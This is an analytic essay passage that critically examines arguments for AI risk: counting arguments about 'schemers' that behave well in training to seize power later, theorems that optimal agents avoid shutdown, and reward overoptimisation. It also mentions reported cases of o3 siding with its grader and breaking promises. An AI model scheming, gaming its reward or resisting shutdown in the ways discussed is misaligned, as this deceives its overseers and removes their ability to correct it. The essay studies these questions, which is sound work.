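Effective accelerationists draw a more cheerful conclusion from thermodynamics. Their claim that physics favours the growth of intelligence builds on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, whose *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013) contains a real theorem. Suppose something copies itself at a rate g, and the copies turn back into raw materials, by the exact reverse of the process, at a rate δ. The total entropy produced per copy is then at least

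k ln(g/δ)

If copying is a million times faster than its reverse, making each copy must produce at least 13.8k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum doesn't imply that matter will tend to reproduce.

England later suggested that matter driven by an outside energy source may, in some conditions, settle into arrangements good at absorbing and dissipating that energy. This is closer to the claim accelerationists need, but it is a hypothesis about particular kinds of driven matter and includes no measure of intelligence.

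Accelerationists also need a claim about speed. The second law gives entropy a direction but doesn't set how fast it must increase, so a universe where entropy increases slowly also obeys the law. Some scientists have proposed that systems always produce entropy at the greatest possible rate, but the science writer Philip Ball (2013) notes that there is no rigorous proof of this.

Even if the proposal were true, it wouldn't single out intelligence. A computer chip and an electric heater that each draw a kilowatt turn almost all of it into heat. In the same room they produce entropy at the same rate, although only the chip can play chess. An accelerationist could reply that intelligent beings find new sources of energy, such as oil and uranium, that would otherwise stay in the ground. Humans have done this so far, but that is a fact about human history and economics, and an intelligent species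 could also decide to use less energy. And if physics did make the growth of intelligence inevitable, that wouldn't be a reason to welcome it.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, uses thermodynamics to argue for restrictions instead. Living things capture energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, and he fears machines that do the same, even if they are no more intelligent than bacteria. He recommends engineering standards that forbid machines from taking energy directly from their environment. The proposal is reasonable as a precaution, and the only fact needed to support it is that a machine with its own energy supply is harder to switch off. But Hossaini is wrong to call life "a glaring exception to thermodynamic decay". Organisms take in energy and give off heat and waste, so the total entropy of an organism and its surroundings still rises.

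### A force from the future

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, tried to derive intelligent behaviour itself from entropy. They considered all the paths that a system might follow from its present state x₀ over a period τ, and defined the entropy of those paths as

S_c(x₀, τ) = −k Σ Pr(path | x₀) ln Pr(path | x₀)

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous motion. They then imagined a force that pushes the system towards states with more varied futures:

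F = T_c ∇S_c

where ∇S_c is the slope of the path entropy and T_c sets the force's strength.

In their simulations, a particle under this force moved to the middle of its box, where it was farthest from the walls. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. A large disc knocked a small disc into a narrow tube, releasing another disc trapped inside, which Wissner-Gross and Freer compared to tool use. Two discs pulled on a string together to bring an object within reach, as pairs of chimpanzees and elephants have done in experiments. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that such forces might provide a general thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* presented the theory as explaining how a world-dominating superintelligence might arise.

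Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force should be zero in the simplest examples. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainties added at each step. If random noise with variance ν disturbs a particle, each step adds ½ ln(2πeν), wherever the particle is. The total is the same from every starting point, so the force, which depends on how the total changes with position, is zero. Kappen argued that the walls of the box do not change this, because particles bounce off them elastically and each bouncing path is a mirror image of one that continues. He accepted that unobserved variables might explain the results with the discs, but not those with the particle in the box or the balanced pole. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the variety of future paths "only partially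 true".

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected more simply in the *New Yorker* that the physics was made up. Real particles don't move so as to keep more possible futures open, and the simulated ones did so because the researchers programmed them to. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, defended the paper as asking what would happen if a different law held, which physicists often do. But he agreed that a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, went too far with its claims to reproduce complex human behaviour and earn money trading stocks.

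Ball's defence of the simulations is fair, but it also shows why they are not evidence about superintelligence. The second law concerns a system's current entropy, and nothing in physics requires a system to maximise the entropy of its possible futures. An AI might keep its options open because its training rewarded doing so, but that behaviour would not follow from the second law.

According to *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), the approach rests on a principle of maximum ignorance, which gives every available future path the same probability. Equal probability is a strong assumption, although it can seem like no assumption at all. The best-known statistical argument for misaligned AI depends on a similar assumption.

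### Most of what?

*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of the argument. If there are many more Xs than Ys in some space of possibilities, we will probably get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In the AI version, many possible goals would lead a system to behave well in training, but its developers intended only a few of them, so we should expect the system to end up with an unintended goal.

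The argument resembles Boltzmann's explanation of why gas fills its box. If each of 100 molecules can be in the left or right half, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Only one of these has every molecule on the left, and 96 per cent have between 40 and 60 there. So we expect to find the gas spread out.

That conclusion depends on treating the arrangements as equally likely. Someone could instead treat each possible number of molecules on the left, from 0 to 100, as equally likely. The chance of finding every molecule on the left would then be 1 in 101, and anyone who watched for a while would expect to see it happen. Both methods count every possibility, but they weight the possibilities differently. A rule that assigns such weights is called a *measure*, and "most" has no definite meaning without one.

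In physics, the measure is volume in phase space, the space of all possible positions and momenta of the molecules. Physicists have good reasons to choose it. By Liouville's theorem, the laws of motion can change the shape of a set of starting states but not its volume, so the states in a large region can't all end up in a small one. Predictions based on the measure also match experiments extremely well.

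But volume alone does not determine probability. In 1911 Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest pointed out that Boltzmann also needed assumptions about how the molecules move, for example that over long periods the gas spends time in each region in proportion to its volume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the step from volume to probability as one of the more significant challenges in the foundations of statistical mechanics.

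Gradient descent has no counterpart to Liouville's theorem, because it is designed to shrink large regions of parameter settings into small ones. Suppose a network has one parameter w and its loss, the score that training tries to reduce, is w²/2. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w by 0.9. After 100 steps, all the starting points between −1 and 1 lie in an interval about 38,000 times narrower, and the number of bad settings outside that interval no longer matters. A counting argument about AI therefore needs to weight settings by how likely training is to reach them.

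### Counting schemers

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) contains the most carefully stated counting argument about AI. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that behaves well in training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this. A model whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems could both benefit from seeming harmless until nobody can stop them. A model that behaves well for other reasons needs a more specific goal, such as doing the task or getting a high score. So more kinds of schemer than non-schemer would do well in training.

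Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the argument. In the "strict" version, training will probably produce a schemer because schemers outnumber the alternatives. He puts more weight on a "hazy" version, in which the large number of possible schemers only justifies giving scheming substantial probability until someone gives a reason to rule it out.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would have shown that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now sees 1,000 new pictures. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, all compatible with perfect performance in training, and fewer than one in a billion of these get even 60 per cent right. If we judged by counting, we would expect the network to do no better than a coin toss, but trained networks do far better.

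They also argue against the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should have equal probability when nobody has a reason to prefer one. The rule gives different answers depending on how people describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 2 metres. If all lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides under 1.5 metres. If all volumes between 1 and 8 cubic metres are equally likely, only 34 per cent do. Goals are even harder to list than cube sizes, and their number depends on how finely someone divides them, as with Mill's similarities.

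One reply from defenders of the counting argument is that the comparison with learning benefits from hindsight, because researchers spent decades finding networks and training methods that generalise, and nobody has yet done the same to avoid scheming. This is partly right, but special precautions against memorisation explain only part of why networks generalise. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could memorise random labels. The same networks generalised well when the labels were real, even without the usual techniques for preventing memorisation. Training was evidently more likely to reach some solutions than others, and the likelier ones often generalised well.

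A more promising answer is to weight each function by how much of the network's parameter space produces it, or by how easily gradient descent reaches it, instead of counting every function once. The success of image classifiers is then no objection, because functions that generalise may occupy more of the space. But this gives up the original count. Schemers might be numerous and each occupy very little of the space, and nobody can find out whether they do by listing their goals.

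The hazy version is defensible partly because its conclusion is so modest. It is a fair reply to someone who is certain that AI systems won't scheme, but a weak reason to think that they will, since similar hazy arguments would have supported giving substantial probability to the view that networks never generalise. Carlsmith himself regards experiments as the most promising source of evidence.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has inner goals distinct from its behaviour, in which case there would be no goals to count. Højmark and colleagues found some evidence against this when they distinguished two motives in o3 that look alike in training. But neither o3 nor the agent that ran right instead of collecting its coin seems to have acquired a goal at random from a huge range of possible goals. Each acquired a simple substitute for the intended goal that its training had rewarded, which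 is much more predictable than a counting argument suggests.

People on opposing sides of debates about AI use counting arguments. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, worried that campaigners in Washington were basing policy proposals on unsound arguments of this kind. Some sceptics use similar arguments about what AI can learn to do. *Counting arguments and AI*, by segyges, reports that Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, in part because a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Language models now hold such conversations every day. Segyges answers that real problems are not random and resemble one another, so a system can learn from one how to handle many others.

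### A free-energy formula for learning

Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, does supply a measure for learning systems. It describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings produce the same behaviour, such as neural networks.

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on a single network. It begins with a prior φ(w), which gives a weight to every setting w of the parameters, and multiplies each weight by how well that setting predicts the data. After n examples, the total remaining weight is an integral, and minus its logarithm is the *free energy*:

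Fₙ = −ln ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss of setting w on the examples. The name comes from physics, where free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. A physical state can have low free energy because its energy is low or because it has many arrangements. Similarly, a type of solution keeps more weight here if it fits the data better or if more parameter settings produce it.

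Watanabe proved how the free energy grows with the amount of data. As stated in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), the formula is

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + Rₙ

Here w₀ is a best possible setting of the parameters, and Rₙ is a remainder whose average stays bounded as n grows. The important new quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the standard for "nearly" becomes stricter. A smaller λ means that more of them remain. The multiplicity m determines a smaller correction. In classical statistics, where there is a single best setting, λ is half the number of parameters, but it is lower when the best settings form a curve or surface.

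An example with two parameters shows the difference. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², it is zero only when both parameters are zero. In the square where each parameter lies between −1 and 1, the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. A second case is a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the correct output is always zero. Its loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. In the same square, the settings with (w₁w₂)² below 0.0001 form a cross with an area of about 0.22, roughly 700 times larger than the disc. λ is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second.

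The theory also describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies the formula to separate regions of parameter space, each with its own λ. Suppose solution A has an average loss 0.01 lower than solution B, but its λ is higher by 40. If we ignore the smaller terms, B has the lower free energy until 0.01n exceeds 40 ln n, at about 43,000 examples. A Bayesian learner would therefore favour B, the simpler solution, at first and then switch to A, the more accurate one.

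Counting arguments lack a result like this, in which the possibilities, their weights and the theorem's conditions are all explicit. The examples must be independent samples from a fixed source. The loss must be an analytic function of the parameters, meaning a power series describes it near every point, and its variation must satisfy a mild bound. The formula is exact only in the limit of unlimited data.

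Actual training does not meet several of these conditions. Many networks use functions with sharp corners, which are not analytic, and *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says that such networks would need a separate theory. In reinforcement learning the data depend on what the model does, so they don't come from a fixed source.

The largest gap is that developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the parameters that the Bayesian calculation makes most probable, though researchers have found the theory a useful guide to how structure develops in real networks. *Learning Capacity* (2023) describes an idealised link in which the noise in gradient descent acts like heat, with a temperature equal to the learning rate divided by the number of examples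 per step. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) derives a long-run distribution for gradient descent that is the Bayesian one adjusted for how easily training can reach each region. These results suggest that the two processes are related, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that whether Watanabe's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds is still a central open question.

Even a positive answer would not settle whether training produces schemers, because the formula includes a model's loss and its λ but not whether its goals are good. If an honest model and a schemer did equally well on the training data, the theory would favour the one with the lower λ, and someone would have to measure λ for both to know which one that is. The simpler solution is not necessarily safer, since "run to the right" may well take up more of parameter space than "collect the coin".

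## What follows from calling an AI an optimiser?

Gradient descent is literally an optimiser, but writers on AI risk often call the trained network an optimiser too, and infer that a powerful network would pursue its goal at everyone else's expense. The mathematics of search doesn't support that inference, because a search can produce things that have no goals.

### Three meanings of one word

People use "optimiser" for a search procedure, for something such a procedure has shaped, and for an agent that pursues a goal.

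| Sense | Example | What the word implies |
|---|---|---|
| Search procedure | Gradient descent | It looks for inputs that give a function a high or low value |
| Product of a search | A car body that engineers refined to cut drag | It did well on whatever the search measured |
| Agent with a goal | Someone saving for a house | It changes its plans when something blocks the goal |

The car has very low drag but isn't trying to reduce it. With AI the difference is easier to miss, as in this argument:

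1. Training optimises the network for reward.
2. The network is therefore a reward optimiser.
3. A reward optimiser will seize control of its own reward if it can.

Line 1 describes a search and line 3 describes an agent. Line 2 follows from line 1 only if "reward optimiser" means a network that earned a lot of reward in training, but with that meaning, line 3 doesn't follow from line 2.

Alex Turner attacked this inference in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may eventually learn what the button does, but no press has strengthened a plan to get the button pressed. Turner therefore sees no reason to assume that the robot would grab the button. He argues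 that reward shapes an agent but does not necessarily become what the agent wants.

The pseudonymous writer gwern answered a question posted on LessWrong, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, by arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner had limited his claim to methods that adjust a network's behaviour after each reward without having it predict consequences. Other systems do predict consequences, such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which searches for moves that it predicts will lead to a win. Its training rewarded winning.

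Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. He had argued that an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training, so training could hardly strengthen thoughts about it. But language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that tampers with its reward for its own sake. The tests in which o3 increasingly sided with its grader are evidence for some kind of reward-seeking, but they don't make the three-line argument valid, because researchers had to establish the result by experiment.

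### Optimisation in bits

Someone who wants to call a system a powerful optimiser needs a way to measure that power. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed counting how small a target the system hits. First rank all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them. Then find the share p of outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Its optimisation power in bits is

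log₂(1/p)

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities scores 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of the second-best of eight equally weighted outcomes, which scores 2 bits.

The score depends on how the outcomes are weighted, and Yudkowsky says the calculation needs a measure. Suppose there are 1,024 outcomes and an AI achieves the best one.

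| Weighting | Share at least as good | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 outcomes count equally | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| The best outcome would happen half the time without the AI | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Someone splits each of the other 1,023 outcomes into 1,024 versions and counts them all equally | 1/1,047,553 | 20 bits |

The AI did the same thing in every row. The second weighting is the most useful for many purposes, because it compares the result with what would have happened anyway. But using it requires working that out, which one commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls "the entire problem".

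The same commenter imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press. One creates the best possible world and the other delivers a taco. The first scores far more bits, so the score describes the result, not the difficulty of getting it or the intelligence of whoever pressed the button. A high score isn't always evidence of an optimiser either. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if any optimiser in the area would manage at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none was at work, even though chance would produce it only once in 1,024 tries.

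Calculating the score requires knowing what the system prefers. Yudkowsky proposes inferring the preferences from some of the system's behaviour, then using them to predict the rest. Talk of goals is justified if the improvement in prediction outweighs the added assumption. This is a good test of whether an AI is an agent, but it requires observing the AI, so the formula cannot be applied to a future system.

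### Systems that return to their course

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without mentioning preferences. Under this definition, an optimising system tends to move from a broad range of starting states into a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way.

His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on the function (x² − 2)². The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2). If the program starts at x = 1, the slope is −4, and with a step size of 0.001 its next estimate is 1.004. It continues until it reaches about 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 1.8 halfway through, the program still ends up at about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

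A team of builders is an optimising system by this definition, because they will rebuild a wall if somebody knocks it down overnight. A tree also qualifies, because it grows back after losing a branch, though it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Billiard balls don't qualify, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap keeps water in a very small region, but it doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't tend to bring back a molecule that has escaped.

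A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimising system under Flint's definition. The definition is therefore broader than agency, and calling an AI an optimising system in his sense doesn't imply that it has plans. According to *Defining optimization*, a page on agent foundations, researchers have not agreed on any formal definition. Flint's definition also needs a measure to say that the target set is "much smaller" than the starting range.

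The advantage of calling an AI a strong optimiser is that a critic can ask which disturbances it overcomes, and whether being switched off is one of them. A ball rolling down a slope recovers from a push but not from a wall across the slope, whereas a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the wall. A program that finds a square root by repeatedly improving an estimate corrects the estimate every time someone changes it, but does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging the computer.

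### Coherence and utility

Some writers have tried to show without any observation that advanced AI will be an agent of a particular kind. They rely on theorems about utility. In decision theory, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) U(s, a)

where Cr(s) is how probable the agent thinks state s is, and U(s, a) is how much it values the result of doing a in that state. A representation theorem proves that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility whenever its preferences satisfy four axioms:

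- Completeness: it can compare any two prospects, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, adding the same chance of C to both doesn't change that.

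An argument about exploitation links the axioms to AI. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. If it starts with an apple, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap until it has the apple back and is three pence poorer. According to the argument, a very capable AI wouldn't let this happen, so it will satisfy the axioms and maximise expected utility.

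Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds a fault at each step. Nobody has an argument of this kind for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest risk of a terrible outcome, but that isn't a guaranteed loss. It is also unclear whether capable systems avoid exploitation. Three directors who vote by majority can collectively prefer plan X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each director's own preferences are consistent, and companies with such boards survive. Consistency also takes effort that an AI might better spend on learning about, for example, the stock market, where a better-informed rival could take its money even if its preferences were consistent.

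The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows, as people have claimed, that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose strategies worse than others open to them. Imagine an agent that prefers a job to the same job with slightly lower pay, but can't compare either with a place at university. It might trade the better-paid job for the university place, then the place for the worse-paid job, and end up with less pay. It can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down, so it doesn't need complete preferences, which would let it compare any two options. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness still works when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, so this point remains in dispute.

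Bales's last objection is the most damaging. Even if an AI did maximise expected utility, we could infer nothing from that about what it will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The agent that paid three pence for its own apple might value a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two. More generally, we can assign a utility of 1 to the complete history of what an agent did and 0 to every other history. By this method, anything can be described as maximising utility perfectly, even a rock.

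The theorem becomes informative once we restrict what the utility function can be about. An AI that gains one unit of utility for each game of chess won, anywhere and at any time, would have a use for almost unlimited computers and electricity. But this alarming conclusion comes from the assumption about chess, and a sceptic will want evidence that training produces such goals. Bales does accept a weaker claim, that pressure to be competent will push AI systems somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they encounter often.

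### Do most goals favour power?

The chess example illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. If the thesis is true, there is less need to know an AI's goals, since nearly all of them would give it reason to take the same dangerous steps. The best-known attempt to prove a version of the thesis is a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

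Their setting is a world with a finite number of states, in which an agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less if a discount rate γ is below 1. The power of a state s is, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many reward functions:

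POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward an optimal policy collects starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't change that. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

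The theorem doesn't depend on rewards being random. It applies to any reward function and covers every way of reassigning that function's numbers to different states. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any one of four states, one of which is being shut down, and maximises only its long-run average reward. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of these, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18. With a thousand states, shutdown would be best in only one case in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this type. If one action leads to a set of options that contains a relabelled copy of the options another action leads to, then, under some further conditions, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the reassignments as the second. In their Pac-Man example, if an arbitrary reward function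 replaces the game's usual scoring, the optimal policy usually still avoids an immediate death, because a living player can reach far more states.

The theorem is correct, but "most" in it means most reassignments of reward, all weighted equally, and developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. The theorem is about optimal policies, which no large trained network has, and Turner has since called the focus on them misleading for alignment work. If he is right that trained systems don't aim for reward, the reward function in the theorem may not describe their goals at all.

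Turner prefers a later result, from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which does not require the agent to be optimal. It requires only that people can change which outcomes a decision-maker brings about by changing its parameters. This covers many ways of making decisions, including some that learn from experience. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the work to goals that an agent learns. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argue that an agent that acquires one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Both results are improvements because they remove the least realistic assumption. However, they still rely on counting across possible parameters or goals, and *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open empirical question whether today's trained systems represent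 shutdown as undesirable.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the count depends on how someone describes the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Suppose there are three ordinary final states and 97 in Dreamland. The highest reward now falls in Dreamland in 97 per cent of the reassignments, so by the same reasoning most agents will choose to go there. If this is right, people can solve the shutdown problem by building a Dreamland. The natural reply is that an intelligent agent would see that those states are all much the same. But then the agent's values aren't spread evenly over states, and the original count no longer supports its conclusion either.

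Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent may not pursue a means even if it would be useful for the agent's goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he could escape punishment, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one must show that AI systems would value power enough to disempower humanity to get it.

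A defender can reply that a misaligned AI might lack concern for others. Thorstad accepts that training can instil somewhat wrong goals, but asks for evidence of errors that extreme. His own evidence against them is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. A model's description of what it would do is a poor guide to its behaviour, as o3 showed when it broke explicit promises.

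The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis differently, using decision theory to work out which choices a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires would probably make. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or leave more options open later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, and concludes that these results support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly. According to Thorstad, Gallow adds that disempowering people might even close off options for the agent by leaving it fewer others to deal with.

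The mathematics supports a modest form of convergence, in which agents with arbitrary goals tend to keep their options open. Defenders of the stronger form can add that real goals aren't arbitrary. Developers want systems that carry out long and difficult projects, and being switched off would interfere with nearly all of those. I think this argument is too important to dismiss, but it rests on what developers are trying to build and would be just as good without the theorem about shuffled rewards.

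### What a good regulator needs

People often cite another theorem, from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, as proof that anything able to control its environment must contain a model of the world, which an AI could use to make plans.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator observes the state of a system and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its Shannon entropy. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with different actions. If the actions lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the action with the more common outcome. If they lead to the same outcome, the variation is unnecessary. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to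 a given state in the same way.

That is all the theorem proves, and "model" in the title means just this fixed pairing of states with actions. A thermostat that heats a cold room and cools a hot one is a model in this sense, though it predicts nothing. A regulator that always does the same thing can be one too, if that action works in every state. Outcomes can also be predictable without being good, since a thermostat that reliably keeps a bedroom at 50 degrees has an outcome entropy of zero. Someone who wants to prove that an AI needs an internal model has to assume more, for example that it can achieve new goals in situations where no fixed response would work.

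### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law concerns what happens when an optimiser has the wrong target, and researchers have both measured this and proved theorems about it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with the amount of one kind of money. When the bank restricts that kind, people and other banks switch to others, and spending no longer tracks it.

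In AI, Goodhart's law usually describes a different mechanism from the one in economics. Developers can't ask people to rate millions of answers, so they train a reward model to predict the ratings, and then train a chatbot to score well with it. The reward model doesn't react to the chatbot as banks react to a government, and it may stay the same while the chatbot finds answers that the reward model overrates. Both versions of the law are about measures becoming less reliable when they are used as targets, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

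Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the AI version in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could look up the "true" score of any answer. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised language models against the imitations. One of their methods was simply to generate n answers and keep the one that the imitation liked best. For this method, the improvement in the true score closely followed the formula

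R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's. More exactly, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the best of n answers,

d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula for R multiplies out to αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the true score peaks with an improvement of α²/(4β). At twice that distance the improvement is gone. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, or the best of about 147 answers, with an improvement of 1. At d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the chosen answer would be no better than a random one, although its score from the imitation would be extremely high. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with βlog d in place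 of βd fitted the results. The true score declined less with reward models that were larger or trained on more data.

These curves were fitted to one family of models from 2022, and the true score doesn't have to fall. Whether it does depends on the errors in the proxy, the measure that stands in for what people want. Suppose the true values of the available options follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone picks the option with the best proxy score. In one case, the proxy adds a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. In the other, it is exactly right for 999 options in 1,000 but overrates the remaining one by a random amount between 100 and 200.

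| Options to choose from | Bits of selection | Average true value, ordinary errors | Average true value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With ordinary errors, harder selection keeps improving the result, though more slowly than the proxy score rises. With rare huge errors, the proxy works better at first, but someone who searches long enough will almost certainly find and choose an overrated option. So to predict whether more optimisation will help or harm, we need to know how wrong the proxy can be about the options the search will reach, as well as the number of bits.

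*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) proves that if an agent may choose any policy, including random mixtures, then some change of policy will raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equally. This is because both rewards are linear in how often the agent visits each state, and when two linear functions point in different directions, it is always possible to increase one while decreasing the other. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists but does not show that training will find it.

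*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, examines how errors arise when reward functions mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. It gives a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads to very bad results once an agent optimises for it. Thorstad describes a similar failure in a game, where an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The 2026 tests of o3 add a case from a much more capable system, since a grader's approval is also a means to getting the task done properly.

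## Does AI self-improvement behave like a chain reaction?

An AI with the wrong goal is more dangerous if it is very capable, and some writers expect AI to become very capable suddenly. They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, a comparison that is older than AI research.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing discussed the objection that a computer can only do what people tell it to do. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early term for a nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few are super-critical, so a single idea may lead them to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical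 too. He described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and didn't offer it as evidence.

In I. J. Good's argument of the 1960s, machines multiply instead of ideas, since each machine can design a better one. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't guarantee it. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor designs one that is 5 points better, the next gain is 2.5 points, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Good needed a further premise about how the size of the gains changes.

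Yudkowsky described what such a premise might look like in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron in it led on average to 1.0006 more. Yudkowsky wrote that it makes a huge difference whether one self-improvement triggers an average of 0.9994 further improvements or 1.0006. He also pointed out that the reactor took years to build but, once running, changed at the speed of nuclear reactions. Slow progress by AI researchers therefore doesn't prove that a self-improving AI would improve slowly.

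### The multiplication factor

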